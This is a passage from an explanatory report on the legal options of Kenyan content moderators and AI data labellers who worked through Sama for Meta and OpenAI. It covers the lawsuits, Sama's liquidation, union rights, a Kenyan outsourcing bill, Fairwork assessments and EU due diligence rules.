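The moderators' lawsuits don't offer a way to hold OpenAI responsible, because they concern work for Meta. A Kenyan court can add a party whose presence it needs to settle a dispute, but OpenAI had no part in the Facebook work or the redundancies that followed, so there would be little reason to add it.

People who labelled text for OpenAI would probably have to bring their own case. Nderi's reasoning would help them because it does not require a contract between the worker and the company in control. OpenAI could raise the same two defences as Meta, though the workers might counter the first by showing that ChatGPT has users in Kenya.

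Control would be harder to prove against OpenAI than against Meta, because there is much less public evidence. The moderators' case against Meta rests on software that they say supervised them minute by minute. OpenAI specified what it wanted labelled, but it is not clear who set the disputed number of passages each person had to label. If Sama did, OpenAI would look more like an ordinary customer. The workers would have a much stronger claim if OpenAI set the target or its staff monitored individual labellers.

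A claim could also rest on OpenAI's knowledge of the danger. The company had ordered examples of violent and sexual text, so it could hardly say the danger was a surprise. But the Kenyan rulings so far concern whether a company controlled the workers, not whether it knew of the danger to them.

### What happens if the contractor disappears

Sama was willing to accept that it was the moderators' employer, which for most of the litigation gave them someone to sue even if Meta escaped liability. This became much less useful to them in 2026.

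*Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (Capital FM, 2026) reported that the lost contract behind the redundancies of 16 April had supported a significant part of Sama's Nairobi operations, and that the company said it had tried and failed to keep the work. In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported, based on a letter to Sama's creditors, that the company was winding down and selling its assets.

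The lawsuits are probably not the only reason for Sama's collapse, since it had just lost so much business. But if legal costs contributed, the moderators' claims have so far hurt the contractor more than the client they most want to hold responsible.

It is not yet clear what the liquidation will leave for the moderators, or whether it covers Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, the Kenyan company they sued. Liquidators generally pay secured lenders first and divide what remains among other creditors. The moderators have no court judgment, so a liquidator may dispute their claims or assign them very little value. Anyone Sama still owes wages or severance pay would compete for the same money.

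Sama's collapse makes Meta's liability much more important. The petitioners ask the court to hold Meta and Sama "jointly and severally" liable for most of the damages, which means each company could have to pay the full amount if the other cannot. If they win on those terms, Meta would bear most of the loss from Sama's collapse. If the court holds only Sama liable, the petitioners could win and collect almost nothing.

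The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation that works on technology, made a similar complaint in November 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports its argument that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing a contractor, unable to hold the company that benefits responsible. The organisation called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. A Kenyan bill would instead limit client companies' liability.

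Some of what the petitioners want may no longer be possible even if they win. They asked for their jobs back, but Sama stopped moderating for Meta in 2023 and is now closing. They also asked for a mental health system in Nairobi, but only for as long as Meta worked with Sama. Compensation and lifelong treatment would still be possible after Sama closes if someone else has to pay for them.

The closure could also affect the evidence. The trial may depend on the terms of Meta's contract with Sama on targets, supervision and pay. Sama's copy of the contract, its payslips and its shift records may now pass to a liquidator with no particular interest in the case. The moderators' lawyers would be wise to ask the court to preserve these records before Sama's offices close.

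## What could unions, governments and supply chain rules change?

Unions, governments and supply chain rules have so far changed little for the people who label data and moderate posts in Nairobi. Workers have set up two organisations since 2023, but neither appears to have won a collective agreement. A Kenyan court strengthened outsourced workers' union rights in June 2026, but a bill before parliament could make it harder to sue the companies that buy their work. A European law comes closest to Wambalo's claim that clients have a duty to know, but it will not apply until 2029.

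### The workers' organisations

On 1 May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT through outsourcing firms voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Two of its members, Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi, were among the four former ChatGPT trainers who petitioned Kenya's National Assembly that year.

The Data Labelers Association recruits people who train AI systems, including those who work alone at home. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day and then pose as a chatbot in sexual conversations with strangers. According to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), the association wants better pay, mental health services and benefits, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. It held one of its largest events at the Nairobi Arboretum in February 2026 to sign up members.

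Article 41 of Kenya's constitution already gives every worker the right to form and join a union, according to Oraro & Company Advocates' *Legal Analysis of Trade Union Recognition and Collective Bargaining* (2026). Making an employer bargain is harder, because the Labour Relations Act requires employers to recognise a union only once a simple majority of eligible staff have joined. An association that isn't a registered union cannot use this route.

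Short contracts make it difficult for a union to build a majority. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sama worker who had one-year contracts, then renewals of one week and then three months. Five of the study's co-authors are members of the moderators' union. Sama's non-disclosure agreements treated information about employees as confidential and lasted five years after the job ended, so a worker who compared hours and targets with colleagues to recruit them could have been in breach.

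Sama promised in a policy not to interfere with unions. But in 2025 Fairwork found that the company had recognised no independent workers' body and taken no steps towards a collective agreement. Workers said that when they asked for higher pay or shorter hours, managers told them they could quit.

Even a recognised union would have bargained with Sama, which had limited room to raise wages without charging its clients more. To get more money from Meta or OpenAI, the union would have needed those companies to join the talks or Sama to pass the cost on to them.

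### Does the 2026 union ruling help?

On 11 June 2026, the Employment and Labour Relations Court ruled that outsourced workers can join a union and benefit from the collective agreement at the workplace where they are deployed, according to *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (Omelo and Nyarianya, 2026). Workers who don't join can pay the union a fee and receive the same terms. The dispute involved the Kenya Plantation and Agricultural Workers Union, a company and an outsourcing firm.

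That account comes from Francis Atwoli, head of the trade union federation COTU, who called the ruling "the biggest achievement" and has an interest in reading it broadly. In The Eastleigh Voice's *COTU backs High Court decision allowing outsourced workers to unionise*, he said COTU would take employers who discriminated against outsourced workers back to court and cite the ruling.

The ruling should cover data workers in principle, since nothing in Atwoli's description confines it to farms, but its practical value to them seems small for now. A sisal cutter hired through an agency can claim the terms of any collective agreement that covers the permanent staff working alongside. Sama's moderators worked in Sama's own offices, where no such agreement existed. They might argue that their real workplace was Meta's software, but that would help only if a collective agreement existed there.

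A second judgment may be more useful. On 24 July 2026 the Court of Appeal held that county health workers kept on repeated short contracts for years were permanent staff, as Khusoko (2026) reports. Fairwork found that Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, even after several years. Sama's workers could try the same argument against their next employer. That employer would presumably answer that a county always needs health workers, whereas a labelling project ends when the client stops ordering.

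### What Kenya's parliament has been asked to do

In July 2023, the four ChatGPT trainers asked the National Assembly to investigate Sama's work for OpenAI and to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work. The Assembly does not appear to have published any findings.

In November 2024 Kenya's Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, introduced a bill on outsourcing. The Kenyan newspaper Nation reports that it was meant to help the country compete with India and the Philippines for outsourcing jobs. The bill would add a section to the Employment Act making an outsourcing company "responsible for any claim" that an employee brings over their employment contract. The company could not defend itself by arguing that somebody else had benefited from the work.

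People have interpreted the bill in opposite ways. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presented it as a response to the complaints of former Sama workers, and quoted a lawyer who worried that strict liability could deter outsourcing firms. The workers who oppose the bill say it makes those firms solely liable and so protects their foreign clients. Fairwork says it could limit the outsourcing firms' liability, which is hard to reconcile with the bill's text.

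The clause, as published in *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) on Mzalendo, a Kenyan site that tracks parliament, does not include the word "solely" or expressly exempt clients. But a court might conclude that, by naming the outsourcing company as responsible, parliament meant to exclude everyone else. That would most damage workers' claims for wages and unfair dismissal, which arise from the contract of service. A claim that Meta violated moderators' constitutional rights through its control of their work might survive.

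The bill also defines outsourcing as handing over an organisation's recurring activities "and decision rights" to another company. The moderators say Meta kept the important decisions, so their lawyers could argue that the new section did not cover the arrangement.

Parts of the bill would help workers. It counts people in outsourced jobs, including remote workers, as employees under both the Employment Act and the health and safety law. This partly meets Nerima Wako-Ojiwa's call on *60 Minutes* for digital work to be recognised. Adding a sentence to the bill saying that the outsourcing firm's liability does not reduce the client's would remove most of the objection.

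President William Ruto's remarks are the best evidence for the workers' suspicions. Speaking about Sama at a public meeting in Nairobi, he said "we have changed the law, so nobody will take you to court again", according to *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* (Mutura, 2025). He was wrong, because the Senate bill had not become law and its published text would make Sama easier to sue. Mzalendo lists another bill of the same name that became law on 11 December 2024, but it deals with matters such as banking and credit. Ruto's words still suggest that the government wanted to protect the industry from lawsuits.

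The Senate passed its bill on 7 August 2025. The following month, 35 workers, including moderators, algorithm trainers and ride-hailing drivers, asked the High Court to stop it. The Oversight Lab supported them. The workers argued that the Senate had ignored their written submissions and legislated at the request of technology companies after Meta lost its appeal in September 2024. They also objected to putting all the liability on local agents when the foreign companies controlled the tools and received the benefit.

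Lawi (2026) reports in *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill* that Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the case as "premature, speculative, and legally unsustainable". He did not decide whether the bill was constitutional. He said the National Assembly could still amend or reject it, and the workers could put their views to its members and return to court if parliament violated their rights. Mzalendo lists the Senate vote as the bill's latest stage and records no presidential assent. While the bill is not law, it does not apply to Wambalo's lawsuit, and the petitioners can still ask for the missing sentence.

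### The appeals to Washington

Workers have also appealed to the American government, since most of the client companies are American. In May 2024, while Ruto was visiting Washington, 97 Kenyan data workers and moderators published an open letter to President Joe Biden. They described their conditions as modern-day slavery and asked him to make American companies respect labour standards abroad.

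In September 2023, before the workers wrote to Biden, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal led other members of Congress in writing to nine AI companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to ask about data workers' pay, working conditions and mental health support. Companies face no penalty for answering such a letter poorly. Neither letter appears to have led to a law, and Biden left office eight months after the workers wrote to him.

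### Voluntary assessment

Fairwork scores a company out of ten, giving a point only where it finds enough evidence that the company meets a standard. Sama invited its first assessment in 2023 and initially scored zero. It then made 24 changes or commitments and finished with five. In the second assessment, completed in October 2025, it scored three.

The lower score doesn't show that conditions got worse. Fairwork said some had improved, but this time it gave no credit for promises that Sama had yet to carry out. It could not confirm seven of the 24 earlier commitments, and Sama had not kept its promise to make one-year contracts the default.

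The second assessment led to another 22 changes or commitments. Sama extended its policy on workplace illness to mental health conditions and deleted contract wording that allowed extra hours without extra pay. It also promised not to hold complaints against workers when their contracts came up for renewal. These changes would help people who kept their jobs.

But Sama could decide how much to reveal. It refused Fairwork access to its sites and would not approve a survey of all staff, so the researchers interviewed 32 workers found through unions, other contacts and social media. Workers also could not have used the score to make Sama keep its promises, and Sama's liquidation has left no one to carry out most of those promises.

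Fairwork now also offers certification to client companies, which would write its standards into their contracts with suppliers. This could address the rates clients pay suppliers, which an assessment of Sama could not. Meta or OpenAI would still have to choose to take part.

### Forced disclosure

European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Tighanimine and colleagues tested whether African workers could use this right to obtain their employment records. Five former workers made requests between November 2024 and March 2025. Three asked Teleperformance, the French company that absorbed Majorel, and two asked Sama, which had an office in the Netherlands.

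Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied. After the workers persisted, three received contracts, a fourth got an appointment letter, and the fifth received neither. Teleperformance sent one worker a broken link and directed others to payslips that required logins they had lost when they left.

The documents support some of the moderators' complaints. Teleperformance hired one of them as a "customer service representative", and another said that recruiters had described the job as translation. A Sama document on the scope of the work did not include the words "content moderation" or mention disturbing material. A court may give such records more weight than a former employee's memory of what a recruiter said.

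Five requests are too few to show how often the method works, and these workers had expert help. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that European law applies to personal data that flows into or out of Europe, but no court or regulator ruled on these requests, so it is unclear whether the companies were legally obliged to answer. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 also gives people a right of access to their data, which may be a simpler basis for a request from a worker in Nairobi.

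Disclosure could help moderators a great deal with evidence, especially now that Sama is closing, though it cannot raise wages by itself. They could ask Meta's Dublin company for the timings they say its software recorded, which might be better proof of Meta's control over their work than anything in Sama's files.

### Binding duties

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to carry out due diligence on their supply chains. This requirement comes close to Wambalo's statement that "it's their job to know". The directive covers services that go into a company's products, which should include data labelling, and it can apply to foreign companies with enough sales in Europe.

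The EU weakened the directive in early 2026. It now covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. Meta is far above that threshold, while OpenAI's coverage depends on its EU revenue. Companies may begin with information reasonably available to them instead of mapping their whole supply chain. This duty is weaker than the one Wambalo demands, because the contractors a client most needs to examine are often the least visible.

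A worker or union in Nairobi will be able to complain to the company and raise concerns with a European regulator, which can impose fines. A worker who wants damages will have to rely on the national law of a European country, because the 2026 changes removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability. The duties start in July 2029 and will not cover what happened to Sama's moderators.

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, has separately worked on new standards for platform work. Its 2025 conference decided that they should include a binding convention as well as a recommendation. A convention binds only the governments that ratify it, so Kenya would have to ratify it and then enforce the rules. The standards would probably do more for people who take tasks from a website, as Joan Kinyua did on Remotasks, than for staff in an outsourcing firm's office.

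| Approach | Who has to act | What a worker in Nairobi can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwork assessment | The outsourcing firm, if it agrees | Nothing |
| European data protection law | The firm that holds the records, if the law covers it | Possibly access to their own data |
| EU due diligence directive, from 2029 | Large client companies | Complaints to the company and a regulator; damages only under national law |
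| ILO platform work convention | Governments that ratify it | Whatever Kenya puts into its own law |

### Would the work leave Kenya?

The main argument against these changes is that clients can take their work elsewhere. Cheruiyot has said technology companies threatened to withdraw investment unless the Senate bill passed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the workers' petition. Ruto said Sama had planned to move to Uganda because of its legal trouble in Kenya.

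The threat is believable. Tighanimine and colleagues note that Scale AI abruptly stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria. Meta replaced Sama with Majorel after Motaung sued, and by 2025 its contractors were employing moderators in Ghana. It is hard to know how much the lawsuits influenced these moves, since companies also change suppliers over price and quality. Lawyers were soon preparing claims over psychological harm in Ghana too, so moving did not end the complaints.

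Uganda would not necessarily have been cheaper for Sama, whose lowest salary from August 2025 was about $266 a month in Kampala and $247 in Gulu, compared with $238 in Kenya. If Sama wanted to move, it was probably not for lower wages, but it might have been to avoid lawsuits. The objection is therefore stronger against legal liability than against a modest pay rise.

Content moderation is harder to move elsewhere than drawing boxes around cars, which almost anyone can do, because a moderator needs to know the language and politics behind a post. This gives moderators some bargaining power, but it is limited because Sama brought people to Nairobi from several other African countries, and another firm could take them somewhere else.

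Automation is a more serious threat in the long run. For now, there seems to be plenty of work. Koebler found in early 2026 that nearly everyone he spoke to in Nairobi had labelled data or moderated content, or knew someone who had. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in 2025, so it evidently expected to need labelled data. But much of the growth has been in tasks for programmers, doctors and other specialists, which may do little to help people who tag images. Jobs can also disappear quickly, as a thousand did when Sama lost a single Meta contract.

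Low pay offers workers little protection against automation. On the earlier estimate, doubling a $2 wage would add about 16% to OpenAI's bill. That could persuade a client to automate where software is already almost good enough, but once software can do a task for a few cents, the client has no reason to pay even the original $12.50 an hour. For the most violent material, automation would spare people an injury but leave those who depended on the job without an income.

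The workers' best response to the threat of relocation is to seek rules that bind the client company wherever its moderators work, rather than rules in one country. If Meta had the same duties towards moderators in Nairobi, Accra and Kampala, it could not avoid those duties by changing contractors, though it might still move for lower wages or a friendlier government. The European directive takes this approach. With stronger rights to compensation, it would give Kenya less reason to compete for jobs by limiting its own workers' claims.
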